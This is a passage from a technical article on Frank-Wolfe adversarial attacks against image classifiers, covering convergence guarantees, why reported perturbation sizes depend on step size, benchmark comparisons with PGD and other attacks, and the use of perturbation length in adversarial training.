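the decrease that the linear approximation predicts for a full move to the LMO's point. It is never negative, because $v = x$ is one of the candidates. It is zero exactly when $\langle \nabla f(x), v - x\rangle \ge 0$ for every allowed $v$, which means that no move within the threat set lowers the loss to first order. That is the definition of a stationary point of the constrained problem. The length of the gradient would be the wrong measure here. At a solution on the boundary the gradient is usually not zero, since the loss would keep falling if the attacker could leave the set.

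For the $\ell_\infty$ ball, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, derive a closed form. Written for minimization, with $g_i$ for the $i$-th partial derivative, it is

$$g(x) = \varepsilon\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_1 + \langle x - x_{\text{ori}}, \nabla f(x)\rangle = \sum_{i=1}^d |g_i|\,\big(\varepsilon + \delta_i\,\text{sign}(g_i)\big).$$

The bracket is the distance from pixel $i$'s current value to the end of its interval that the LMO picks. A pixel adds nothing to the gap if its derivative is zero or it is already at that end. In the two-pixel problem of the previous section, the solution $(1, 0.25)$ has one pixel of each kind.

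If $f$ is convex, the gap also bounds how far the loss is from its best value. A convex function lies above all of its linear approximations, so for a minimizer $x^*$

$$f(x) - f(x^*) \le \langle \nabla f(x), x - x^*\rangle \le g(x).$$

*Conditional gradient methods on unbounded feasible regions* (Díaz Millán, Lu and Ugon, 2026) uses the gap as a stopping certificate, because once the gap is below a tolerance, so is the excess loss. The two-pixel loss is convex, and along the Frank-Wolfe run the gap is 2, 6, 3.11, 0.44, 2.16 and 0.16, while the excess loss is 1.125, 1.125, 0.681, 0.014, 0.405 and 0.005. The excess loss is below the gap at every step, but the bound is loose, and the gap sometimes rises.

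The first inequality fails for a neural network because the attack loss is not convex. Braun and colleagues call the gap a local property, generally unrelated to the distance from the global minimum. The gap is zero at every local minimum, including one where the classifier still labels the image correctly.

The gap can also be nearly zero at the start of an attack. Suppose the attack is untargeted with cross-entropy loss, and the classifier gives the true label probability $p$. The absolute values of the loss's derivatives with respect to the class scores sum to $2(1-p)$. At $p = 0.999999$ that sum is two millionths, and the pixel gradients shrink in the same proportion, so the gap at the original image may be tiny before the attack has made any progress. Conversely, an attack can cross the decision boundary while the gap is still large, and most attackers would stop there.

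### The theorem and its proof

Lacoste-Julien (2016), in *Convergence Rate of Frank-Wolfe for Non-Convex Objectives*, proved the $1/\sqrt{t}$ rate for the algorithm without momentum. With a suitable step-size rule, the smallest gap up to iteration $t$ is essentially at most $\sqrt{2h_0LD^2/(t+1)}$. Here $h_0 = f(x_0) - f(x^*)$ is the excess loss at the original image, and $x^*$ is now the best image in the threat set.

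The constants $L$ and $D$ come from two assumptions that Chen and colleagues share. The attack loss is $L$-smooth, meaning that

$$f(x') \le f(x) + \langle \nabla f(x), x' - x\rangle + \tfrac{L}{2}\|x' - x\|_2^2$$

for all $x$ and $x'$, and no two points of the threat set are more than $D$ apart in $\ell_2$ distance. Their Theorem 4.4 covers the attack with momentum $\beta$ and the constant step size

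$$\gamma = \sqrt{\frac{2h_0}{C_\beta L D^2 T}}, \qquad C_\beta = \frac{3-\beta}{1-\beta}.$$

Under these conditions the smallest gap among the iterates satisfies

$$\min_t\, g(x_t) \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,C_\beta L D^2 h_0}{T}}.$$

The proof starts by applying the smoothness inequality to one step of the attack. The step has length $\gamma\|v_t - x_t\|_2 \le \gamma D$, so

$$f(x_{t+1}) \le f(x_t) + \gamma\langle \nabla f(x_t), v_t - x_t\rangle + \tfrac12 L D^2\gamma^2.$$

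Without momentum, the inner product would be exactly $-g(x_t)$. With momentum, the LMO minimizes $\langle m_t, \cdot\rangle$ instead, and its answer may not be the best one for the true gradient. Let $\hat v_t$ be the point it would return for the true gradient. Because $\langle m_t, v_t\rangle \le \langle m_t, \hat v_t\rangle$,

$$\langle \nabla f(x_t), v_t - x_t\rangle \le -g(x_t) + \langle \nabla f(x_t) - m_t,\, v_t - \hat v_t\rangle \le -g(x_t) + D\,\|\nabla f(x_t) - m_t\|_2.$$

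Next comes a bound on the momentum error $e_t = \|\nabla f(x_t) - m_t\|_2$. From the definition of $m_t$, the error is $\beta$ times the distance between the new gradient and the old average. The gradient changes by at most $L\gamma D$ in one step, so $e_t \le \beta(L\gamma D + e_{t-1})$. The average starts at the first gradient, which makes $e_0 = 0$, and a geometric series gives

$$e_t \le (\beta + \beta^2 + \cdots)\,\gamma L D \le \frac{\gamma L D}{1-\beta}.$$

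(This step needs the gradient itself to change by at most $L$ times the distance moved. For a nonconvex $f$ that is a stronger condition than the one-sided inequality above, though it is what most people mean by smoothness.)

Putting the pieces together, each step satisfies

$$f(x_{t+1}) \le f(x_t) - \gamma\, g(x_t) + \gamma^2 L D^2\Big(\frac{1}{1-\beta} + \frac12\Big).$$

Summed over $T$ steps, the loss terms cancel except for the first and the last, and the loss cannot fall by more than $h_0$ in total. Dividing by $\gamma T$ leaves

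$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} g(x_t) \le \frac{h_0}{\gamma T} + \frac{\gamma\, C_\beta L D^2}{2}.$$

A large $\gamma$ makes the first term small and the second large. The theorem's $\gamma$ makes them equal, which minimizes their sum. The smallest gap is no larger than the average gap.

The sum runs over $x_0$ to $x_{T-1}$, but the algorithm returns $x_T$. To get an image that the theorem covers, an attacker has to compute the gap at every step and keep the iterate with the smallest gap. This takes almost no computation on the $\ell_\infty$ ball, but the attacker must use the current gradient rather than the momentum average that the attack passes to the LMO.

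Momentum makes the guarantee worse. The required number of steps grows in proportion to $C_\beta$, which is 3 without momentum and 21 at $\beta = 0.9$. Part of this constant comes from a loose bound in the proof. The geometric series sums to $\beta/(1-\beta)$, and keeping the $\beta$ in the numerator replaces $C_\beta$ by $(1+\beta)/(1-\beta)$, which is 1 without momentum and 19 at $\beta = 0.9$. The rest comes from the method of proof, which treats any difference between $m_t$ and the current gradient as an error, so no proof of this kind could show the speed-up that momentum brings in practice.

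### How many steps the guarantee needs

For an $\ell_\infty$ ball, $D = 2\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. With the ImageNet values $d = 268{,}203$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $D^2$ is about 2,682. The other two constants are unknown, so the table uses $L = 1$ and $h_0 = 10$ for illustration. In a targeted attack with cross-entropy loss, an excess of 10 means the target label starts with a probability of about 1 in 22,000, if the best attacked image brings the loss close to zero. The table gives the number of steps needed for the bound on the smallest gap to fall to 1.

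| Data and $\varepsilon$ | $D^2$ | Without momentum | Theorem 4.4, $\beta = 0.9$ | Average steps in the experiments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, 0.05 | 2,682 | 54,000 | 1.1 million | 4.8 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 282 | 5,600 | 119,000 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 12 | 240 | 5,100 | – |

The step size is equally far from practice. For the ImageNet row, the theorem's $\gamma$ is about 0.000018, while Chen and colleagues used 0.1. With $\gamma$ fixed at 0.1, the second term of the averaged bound stays at about 2,800 however long the attack runs, so the bound does not shrink to zero.

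A different $L$ would change these numbers, but $L$, $D$ and $h_0$ all cancel when the theorem's bound is compared with a bound on the gap at the original image. Call that gap $g$. A single ordinary step of size $g/(LD^2)$ would lower the loss by at least $g^2/(2LD^2)$, and the loss can fall by at most $h_0$. The starting gap is therefore at most $\sqrt{2LD^2h_0}$, provided $h_0$ is no larger than $LD^2/2$. The theorem's bound is smaller than this only when $T > C_\beta$. With $\beta = 0.9$, the theorem guarantees nothing in the first 21 steps beyond what already held at the original image, and the attacks in the experiments finished in about five.

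A very small $L$ does not make the guarantee useful either. With the same $h_0$, $L$ would have to be about 0.000004 for the bound to reach 1 within five steps on ImageNet. The loss would then be so close to linear that one FGSM step would come within 0.003 of the best loss in the threat set. But in Chen and colleagues' experiment, FGSM succeeded on 1.2% of the images, while the iterative attacks succeeded on all of them.

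The Euclidean norm may make the guarantee look weaker than it is. Lacoste-Julien's analysis is affine invariant, so $L$ and $D$ can be measured in whichever norm gives the smallest product. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the squared diameter of the ImageNet threat set is only 0.01. The matching smoothness constant can be up to $d$ times larger than the Euclidean one, which would leave the guarantee unchanged, but it could also be much smaller than that. As far as the literature on the attack shows, nobody has measured this constant for these networks.

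The attacker doesn't know $L$ or $h_0$, so they cannot compute the theorem's $\gamma$. Pokutta's proof for the method without momentum uses $\gamma = 1/\sqrt{T+1}$, which depends on neither constant. The bound on the average gap becomes $(2h_0 + LD^2)/(2\sqrt{T+1})$, and the ImageNet example takes 1.8 million steps.

Adaptive step-size rules are a better way to handle an unknown $L$. Khademi and Silveti-Falls estimate the local smoothness from the change between consecutive gradients, and raise the estimate until the step lowers the loss enough. Their guarantee for nonconvex problems has the same form, and the loss never rises, but the method requires extra forward passes. *Auto-Conditioned Frank-Wolfe Algorithms* (2026) extends this kind of nonconvex analysis to away and pairwise steps. These results remove the need to know $L$ but still assume that it exists.

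### ReLU networks are not smooth

For most image classifiers, the gradient has no finite Lipschitz constant $L$. A ReLU unit passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero, so its slope jumps at zero. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several values, has similar jumps. Two images on either side of a jump can be arbitrarily close while their gradients differ by a fixed amount, so no finite $L$ can bound the change in gradient by $L$ times the distance between the images.

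The gap also works less well when the loss is nonsmooth. Take $f(\delta) = |\delta|$ on the interval from $-1$ to 1. At $\delta = 0.001$ the gradient is 1 and the LMO returns $-1$, so the gap is 1.001, although the loss is only 0.001 above its minimum. Smoothing the loss first only partly fixes this. *Frank-Wolfe with Moreau Envelope Smoothing for Nonsmooth Nonconvex Problems* (2026) points out that the gap of the smoothed problem does not by itself measure stationarity for the original one.

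Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the smoothness assumption does not hold for general networks, but cite a 2018 result by Santurkar and colleagues that batch normalization, a layer that rescales activations, makes the optimization landscape significantly smoother. That result is about the loss as a function of the network's parameters. In a footnote, Chen and colleagues extend it to the input, arguing that the first layer multiplies its weights by the input, so the weights and the input play mirrored roles in backpropagation.

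I find this weak support for the assumption, or rather, it supports a different one:

 a smoother landscape can still have kinks. Batch normalization also behaves differently in a trained classifier, where it applies a fixed rescaling that one could fold into the neighbouring weights. Any smoothing that depends on the statistics of a training batch is gone by the time of the attack. And the MNIST network, as Chen and colleagues describe it, has ReLU and max-pooling layers and no batch normalization.

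*Optimal Algorithms for Nonsmooth Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization with Constraints* (Buzaglo and Kornowski, 2026) deals with the kinks directly and names adversarial attacks among its applications. It replaces the gradient at $x$ with weighted averages of gradients from within a small distance $r$ of $x$, and takes the smallest gap that any such average gives. For the function $|\delta|$ near $\delta = 0$, gradients from the two sides cancel and this gap is zero, as it should be.

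Their projection-free algorithm differs from the attack of Chen and colleagues because it runs many Frank-Wolfe iterations inside an outer loop. Its guarantee is also less practical. With gradients of length at most 1, $r = 1$ and the same ImageNet values, the parameters in their theorem require about 100 million gradient evaluations for an expected gap of 1.

A second approach keeps the loss's kinks in its model. *On a Frank-Wolfe Approach for Abs-smooth Functions* (2023) treats functions built from smooth pieces and absolute values, a class that includes the losses of ReLU networks. Each step minimizes a piecewise linear approximation over the threat set, whereas the ordinary method minimizes a linear one. In *Abs-Smooth Frank-Wolfe Method*, Tadinada, Pokutta and Walther (2026) add momentum and prove convergence rates, but only for convex objectives. Their subproblem can require a series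 of linear programs with a constraint for every absolute value in the model. In an image classifier, that could mean a constraint for every ReLU unit, and the attack would lose the closed-form LMO that makes it fast.

### Projected gradient descent has the same rate

The corresponding theorem for projected gradient descent uses a different measure of stationarity, the gradient mapping

$$G_\eta(x) = \frac1\eta\Big(x - \Pi_{\mathcal{X}}\big(x - \eta\nabla f(x)\big)\Big).$$

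This is the displacement that one projected step produces, divided by the step size $\eta$. Without constraints it is just the gradient, and it is zero exactly at stationary points. With $\eta = 1/L$, each step lowers an $L$-smooth loss by at least $\|G_\eta(x_t)\|_2^2/(2L)$. The same telescoping argument then gives

$$\min_t \|G_\eta(x_t)\|_2 \le \sqrt{\frac{2Lh_0}{T}}.$$

Both methods thus have a $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate, as Lacoste-Julien notes, though on slightly different measures. The projection bound doesn't include the diameter $D$, mostly because the measures have different units. The gap is a gradient times a distance, while the gradient mapping has the units of a gradient. The missing $D$ is therefore only weak evidence that projection is much faster in high dimensions.

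Buzaglo and Kornowski prove inequalities that relate the gap to the gradient mapping. Combined with smoothness, one of them implies that the gap after a projected step is at most $2D$ times the length of the gradient mapping before it. By this bound, projected gradient descent needs about 215,000 steps to reach a gap of 1 in the ImageNet example, compared with 54,000 for Frank-Wolfe without momentum and 1.1 million with it. Projected gradient descent may need four times as many steps as Frank-Wolfe without momentum only because the conversion is crude.

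The link is weaker in the other direction. The gap is at least $\eta\|G_\eta(x)\|_2^2$, so a gap that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ only forces the gradient mapping to shrink like $T^{-1/4}$. The guarantee for projected gradient descent carries over to the gap at the same rate, but converting the Frank-Wolfe guarantee into a bound on the gradient mapping halves its exponent. This theory gives no reason to expect Frank-Wolfe to be the faster attack on smooth problems.

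Neither theorem describes the attacks people run. With constant step sizes, signed PGD and Frank-Wolfe both keep jumping between points on the smooth two-pixel problem, and PGD's gap alternates between 1 and 1.5.

Pokutta describes the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate as optimal for the algorithm, so a better proof is unlikely to improve the exponent. Convergence can be slower with noisy gradients, which arise when a classifier randomizes its inputs or layers. Buzaglo and Kornowski prove that halving the target gap can then multiply the required number of gradients by 16, compared with 4 when gradients are exact.

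### The gap as a stopping measure in adversarial training

The gap has been more useful as a measurement than as the subject of a theorem. Adversarial training fits a network to attacked images, which an attack must regenerate throughout training. To measure how well the attack solves its optimization problem for each image, Wang and colleagues computed the gap from the closed form above and called it the First-Order Stationary Condition. They used PGD as the attack, but the measure applies to any attack on the $\ell_\infty$ ball, since computing it requires only the gradient and the current perturbation.

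The gap has an advantage over the loss because its target value, zero, is known. Wang and colleagues followed 20 CIFAR-10 images through the steps of a PGD attack on a robust model. The gap fell consistently towards zero for all of them, while the loss levelled off at widely different values. They also sorted attacked test images into 20 groups by gap, from 0 to 0.1. Groups with a lower gap had lower accuracy and higher loss, and both relations were roughly linear. On this model, a small gap therefore went with a strong attack, although the theory doesn't require this. The link probably holds better on robust models than on others, because they are less often so confident that their gradient vanishes.

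Models trained with different PGD step sizes had almost the same final loss distributions, but their gap distributions differed. The more robust models had more of their gaps near zero. The relation between gap size and robustness was different early in training, where replacing PGD with the much weaker FGSM for the first 20 epochs improved the final robustness.

This led to a schedule in which the attack on each image stops as soon as its gap falls below a threshold

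$$c_t = \max\Big(c_{\max} - \frac{t}{T'}\,c_{\max},\ 0\Big),$$

where $t$ now counts training epochs. Wang and colleagues set $c_{\max} = 0.5$, and on CIFAR-10 the threshold reached zero at epoch $T' = 100$ of 120. From then on PGD ran for its full ten steps unless the gap was exactly zero. The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8/255$. The curriculum method also moves from weak to strong attacks, but it controls their strength by the number of PGD steps. The last column is for a PGD attack with the loss function of Carlini and Wagner.

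| Network | Training | Clean images | 20-step PGD | Carlini-Wagner loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8-layer | standard PGD | 66.31 | 40.02 | 36.33 |
| 8-layer | curriculum | 72.40 | 40.12 | 35.77 |
| 8-layer | gap threshold | 72.17 | 42.40 | 37.26 |
| WideResNet | standard PGD | 87.3 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
| WideResNet | curriculum | 77.43 | 46.06 | 42.28 |
| WideResNet | gap threshold | 85.03 | 48.70 | 47.27 |

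The curriculum is the more informative baseline, because both methods start with weak attacks and differ mainly in how they measure attack strength. Using the gap as the measure gives better results in all four robustness comparisons. Compared with standard training, it gains two to three points under PGD but less than one point under the Carlini-Wagner loss, so some of the gain may be specific to the attack used in training.

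Wang and colleagues also prove that training converges up to an error proportional to the largest gap they tolerate. They assume that the classification loss is strongly concave over each image's threat set. This makes the attack problem convex when stated as minimization, so a small gap guarantees a nearly worst-case image. Without this assumption, the attack could stop at a weak local solution with a gap of zero, and the trainer couldn't detect this from the gap alone.

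## Why the perturbations came out smaller than PGD's

Convergence theory gives no reason to prefer Frank-Wolfe to PGD, so the case for it has to come from experiments. The first results looked favourable. Chen and colleagues found that their Frank-Wolfe attack needed little more than half as many steps as plain PGD and slightly fewer than PGD with momentum. On photographs, its largest pixel change was less than half that of either PGD attack.

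### The white-box results

Chen and colleagues attacked two standard models, a six-layer MNIST network with 99.3% accuracy and the ImageNet network Inception V3, with 78.0%. They ran targeted $\ell_\infty$ attacks on 1,000 MNIST images and 250 ImageNet images, and chose the step sizes by grid search. Besides FGSM and PGD, they ran PGD with momentum, usually called MI-FGSM. The last column of the table gives the largest change to any pixel, averaged over images.

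| Data and $\varepsilon$ | Attack | Success | Average steps | Largest pixel change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0.3 | FGSM | 21.5% | 1 | 0.300 |
| | PGD | 100% | 6.2 | 0.277 |
| | PGD with momentum | 100% | 4.0 | 0.279 |
| | Frank-Wolfe | 100% | 3.3 | 0.256 |
| ImageNet, 0.05 | FGSM | 1.2% | 1 | 0.050 |
| | PGD | 100% | 8.7 | 0.049 |
| | PGD with momentum | 100% | 5.0 | 0.049 |
| | Frank-Wolfe | 100% | 4.8 | 0.019 |

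All three iterative attacks succeeded on every image, so PGD left no errors for Frank-Wolfe to find.

Most of the difference in speed probably comes from momentum. Adding it to PGD cut the ImageNet average from 8.7 steps to 5.0, and Frank-Wolfe, which also uses momentum, took 4.8. The gap is larger on MNIST, where Frank-Wolfe took 3.3 steps and momentum PGD took 4.0. Chen and colleagues give no error bars and no results for Frank-Wolfe without momentum, so it is hard to tell how much the averaging step contributes.

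The difference in pixel changes is much bigger on ImageNet. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, Frank-Wolfe's change of 0.019 is about 5 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, and PGD's 0.049 is about 12. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to how each method handles the constraint. PGD's gradient steps often leave the threat set, and the projection then puts the image on or near the boundary. They call Frank-Wolfe more "conservative" because it never leaves the set.

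### What the step sizes allow

Projection alone can't explain why PGD's perturbations were larger, because projecting onto the $\ell_\infty$ ball is just clipping, which never makes a perturbation larger. A PGD image reaches the boundary because the gradient steps carry it there. If the steps are small and the attack stops early, no clipping occurs.

The numbers that Chen and colleagues report are enough to check whether step size explains the gap, although the paper does not include this calculation. The weighted-average formula limits every pixel's change to $\varepsilon\,(1 - (1-\gamma)^t)$ after $t$ steps. At their ImageNet setting of $\gamma = 0.1$, the limit is 0.017 after four steps and 0.020 after five. The attack took 4.8 steps on average, and the largest pixel change in each image averaged 0.019. The step counts must have varied between images, but the limit is a concave function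 of $t$, so an average of 4.8 steps allows an average change of at most 0.020. The attack therefore moved almost as far from the original image as its step size permitted.

This is expected, because the measure records only the largest change. It reaches the limit if the LMO pushes even one of the image's 268,203 coordinates in the same direction at every step, unless that coordinate hits the end of the legal pixel range. The same is true of PGD, where the limit is $t$ times the step length, capped at $\varepsilon$. For these short attacks, the largest pixel change therefore depends almost entirely on the step size and the number of steps.

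| Steps | Frank-Wolfe, $\gamma = 0.1$ | PGD, step 0.03 | PGD, step 0.01 | PGD, step 0.004 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.017 | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.040 |
| 20 | 0.044 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

The tuned PGD step size on ImageNet was 0.03, with or without momentum, so both PGD attacks could reach the boundary in two steps. With a step size of 0.004, no pixel could have moved more than 0.02 in five steps.

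The grid search did not include such a step. For PGD on ImageNet, it covered steps from 0.01 to 0.5, and any step of 0.1 or more sends every pixel with a nonzero gradient to one end of its interval at every iteration. For Frank-Wolfe, the values of $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.9 correspond to signed steps between 0.005 and 0.045. Even with the smallest step in its search, PGD would have had to succeed within about two iterations to match Frank-Wolfe's 0.019. Chen and colleagues also don't state which outcome they tuned for. If they tuned for the number of iterations, the search did not favour small perturbations from PGD.

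Chen and colleagues don't report a run of PGD with small steps, so we can't be sure it would have succeeded on all 250 images in five iterations, but it would have been very similar to Frank-Wolfe. A momentum PGD attack with a step of 0.005 and the same gradient average takes the same first step as Frank-Wolfe with $\gamma = 0.1$. After that, the two updates differ only in Frank-Wolfe's pull-back. After five steps, a pixel that always moves in one direction has moved 0.025 under PGD and 0.020 under Frank-Wolfe. Large steps also seem to work badly on this network, since FGSM's single step of 0.05 almost always failed, while Frank-Wolfe found an error within about 0.02 of every, or nearly every, original image. Smaller steps might therefore have made PGD faster too.

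MNIST gives a second check, because the tuned $\gamma$ there was 0.5. With that value, the perturbation can be at most 0.263 after three steps and 0.281 after four. The attack took 3.3 steps on average, so the average perturbation can be at most 0.268, and the reported value is 0.256. The Frank-Wolfe perturbations were 85% of $\varepsilon$ on MNIST and 38% on ImageNet. The different step sizes explain this large gap, which a general tendency to stay inside the ball would not.

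### Longer runs approach the boundary

If early stopping and small steps keep the perturbation small, longer attacks should no longer produce smaller perturbations than PGD. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts ran 20-step Frank-Wolfe attacks on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, against standard and robust versions of three architectures. The largest pixel change was close to $\varepsilon$ for both kinds of model, although the perturbation's $\ell_2$ norm was greater on the robust ones.

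The word "distortion" has caused some confusion because it has been used for different quantities. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts use it to mean $\ell_2$ length, and cite Chen and colleagues for the observation that Frank-Wolfe attacks have low distortion on standard models. But Chen and colleagues measured the largest pixel change, which was near its maximum in the 20-step attacks.

The perturbation size depends on the step-size schedule as well as the number of steps. With the decreasing schedule $c/(c+k)$, the first step goes all the way to the FGSM image on the boundary of the $\varepsilon$-ball, so the attack has no initial phase in which all pixel changes are small. If that image already fools the classifier and the attack stops there, the perturbation has the full size $\varepsilon$.

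The conference version of the paper by Chen and colleagues adds a targeted attack on a robust CIFAR-10 model, again with $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Frank-Wolfe's size advantage practically disappeared in this test. Measured in units of 1/255, the average largest pixel change was 7.49 for PGD, 7.60 for PGD with momentum and 7.48 for Frank-Wolfe. The attacks took 15.6, 15.8 and 15.8 steps on average, about three times as many as Frank-Wolfe had needed on ImageNet, and their success rates were 24.0%, 24.1% and 24.3%. The averages for pixel change and steps probably include the roughly three quarters of attacks that failed, which would have run to the step limit.

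### When a small perturbation is useful

The usual test of robustness counts an image as broken if the attack finds a misclassified version anywhere in the threat set, here a fixed ball. A smaller perturbation doesn't improve the result, so a largest change of 0.049 counts the same as one of 0.019. The three iterative attacks on ImageNet tied on this test.

Adversarial training, by contrast, requires the image in the ball with the highest classification loss. A small perturbation can be a bad sign here, because an attack that stops at the first error may miss images with much higher loss further out. The highest-loss image can lie in the interior of the ball, but a small $\gamma$ with an early stop keeps the attack near the original image wherever that image is.

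Size matters in itself to someone who wants the smallest change that causes an error. That is a different optimization problem. For an image with true label $y$, it is

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_p \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{predicted label of } x_{\text{ori}}+\delta \ne y, \qquad x_{\text{ori}}+\delta \in [0,1]^d.$$

The perturbation's size is now the objective, and misclassification is a constraint. The set of misclassified images is generally not convex, so averaging two of them can give an image that the classifier labels correctly, and the basic Frank-Wolfe method does not apply. The radius $\varepsilon$ no longer appears in the problem, but it directly affects the Frank-Wolfe attack. At $\gamma = 0.1$, doubling $\varepsilon$ doubles the length of the first step, although the nearest misclassified image is the same.

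*AttackBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Cinà, Rony and colleagues, distinguishes fixed-budget attacks, which look for the worst error within a given radius, from minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest successful change. It compares 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. To put both kinds on the same scale, the benchmark searches for the smallest radius at which each fixed-budget attack still succeeds.

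Their score compares each attack with the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found for each image. An attack that matches this best result on every image scores 100%, and the score falls the further its curve of accuracy against $\varepsilon$ lies above the best curve. The table gives the scores of the top five attacks on each dataset under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, and a dash means the attack was not in the top five. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and the basic iterative method (BIM) is nearly the same as signed PGD.

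| Attack | Built for | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APGD aimed at several wrong labels in turn | fixed budget | 97.6 | 99.2 |
| APGD | fixed budget | 97.5 | 97.0 |
| BIM | fixed budget | 94.6 | 98.0 |
| PGD | fixed budget | 93.2 | – |
| Primal-dual proximal gradient descent (PDPGD) | minimum norm | 90.8 | 98.2 |
| Fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) | minimum norm | – | 98.2 |

These scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that projection makes perturbations large, because attacks that project at every step came close to the smallest known $\ell_\infty$ perturbations once they also searched over the radius. Only two of the nine models in the comparison were undefended, so this evidence is mostly about robust models, whereas the original claim was about standard ones. Cinà and colleagues also found that no top-ranked attack used a fixed step size, another sign of how much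 the step size matters.

Under other norms, attacks built to find small perturbations do better. For $\ell_2$, decoupled direction and norm (DDN) ranked first on ImageNet and level with APGD on CIFAR-10. For $\ell_0$, which counts changed values, σ-zero ranked first on both, with 98.4% and 99.8%. Such attacks don't always score well, though. DeepFool, an older minimum-norm attack, scored only 46.8% on CIFAR-10 under $\ell_\infty$. No Frank-Wolfe attack was in the top five for any norm.

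*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) turned APGD into a minimum-norm attack that needs no separate search over radii. The attack first makes a linear estimate of the distance to an error. If the true label's score leads by $m$, and $g$ is the gradient of that lead, the estimate under $\ell_\infty$ is $m/\|g\|_1$. The attack then takes projected gradient steps in a ball. Its radius shrinks towards the size of the smallest successful perturbation so far after a success, and grows after a failure.

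Scionis and colleagues combined this attack with six others, including PDPGD, FMN, DDN and σ-zero. None was a Frank-Wolfe attack. For each norm, a greedy procedure divided a limited number of forward and backward passes among the attacks. Under $\ell_\infty$ it gave the new version of APGD 7,500 of the 12,000 passes per image and split the rest between PDPGD and FMN. Under $\ell_2$ it chose the new APGD and two other attacks, but not DDN.

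They compared these ensembles with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks used as a standard robustness test at one radius. Over the whole range of $\ell_\infty$ radii, their 12,000-pass ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of 13 robust models that were not used to build it. At AutoAttack's usual $\ell_\infty$ radius, the ensemble did so on only 5 of the 13, and AutoAttack was ahead by an average of 0.2 percentage points. AutoAttack needed at most about 6,700 passes per image on any of those models.

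## Perturbation length as a signal in adversarial training

The largest pixel change in a short attack depends mostly on the attacker's step size, while the Euclidean length of a Frank-Wolfe perturbation depends more on the model under attack. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (CVPR 2022) use that length to decide how many attack steps to use during training.

### One-step training and its sudden failure

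Adversarial training looks for network weights $\theta$ that keep the classification loss low on attacked images:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(x+\delta, y; \theta)\Big].$$

The inner maximization is the untargeted attack problem with $f = -\ell$. Nobody can solve it exactly for a large network, so the trainer runs a $K$-step attack on every batch of images and updates the weights on the attacked images. Ten-step PGD training needs about eleven times as many passes as ordinary training, including the passes for the update. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) points out that generating the attacked images takes most of the computation even when training starts from a pretrained network.

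Training on one-step FGSM images brings this down to two passes per batch. It works for a while, but then the model may lose nearly all its resistance to multi-step attacks within a single epoch (one pass through the training images). In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, the model still resists the one-step attack it trains on.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) tracked the collapse on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. Most of the drop occurred between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, as accuracy under attack fell from 44% to 11% while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. Weak multi-step attacks were also misleading, since accuracy under a three-step PGD attack with small steps rose to 86% after the collapse.

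The first popular remedy was to start FGSM from a random point in the threat set. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), showed that this does not prevent the collapse. They instead penalized differences between gradients at neighbouring points, which makes training much slower because it requires differentiating through a gradient. The random start is also unpredictable. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) reports that, on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the same random-start recipe gave 42.95% accuracy under AutoAttack with a ResNet-18 and 0.00% with the larger WideResNet-28-10.

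### The distortion ratio

An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation is longest in the Euclidean sense when every pixel has moved by the full $\varepsilon$, which gives a length of $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. The distortion ratio measures a perturbation against that maximum:

$$\rho = \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\varepsilon\sqrt d}.$$

Its square is the average over pixels of $(\delta_i/\varepsilon)^2$, so $\rho$ is close to 1 only if nearly all pixels are near the boundary.

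For a Frank-Wolfe attack, the ratio has an exact relation to the gradients along the way. The perturbation after $K$ steps is a weighted average $\delta_K = \sum_l \alpha_l s_l$ of the LMO's answers, with weights that sum to one. Each answer $s_l$ has entries $\pm\varepsilon$, so its length is $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. If $\beta_{lj}$ is the angle between answers $l$ and $j$, their inner product is $\varepsilon^2 d\cos\beta_{lj}$. Multiplying out the squared length of the average and dividing by $\varepsilon^2 d$ gives

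$$\rho^2 = \sum_{l,\,j}\alpha_l\,\alpha_j\cos\beta_{lj}.$$

The products $\alpha_l\alpha_j$ also sum to one, and the terms with $l = j$ have a cosine of 1. Writing each cosine as $1 - (1-\cos\beta_{lj})$ therefore leaves

$$\rho = \sqrt{1 - 2\sum_{l<j}\alpha_l\alpha_j\,(1-\cos\beta_{lj})}.$$

This is Theorem 1 of Tsiligkaridis and Roberts. It becomes more concrete if $k_{lj}$ counts the pixels at which answers $l$ and $j$ have opposite signs. The cosine is then $1 - 2k_{lj}/d$, and

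$$\rho^2 = 1 - \frac4d\sum_{l<j}\alpha_l\alpha_j\,k_{lj}.$$

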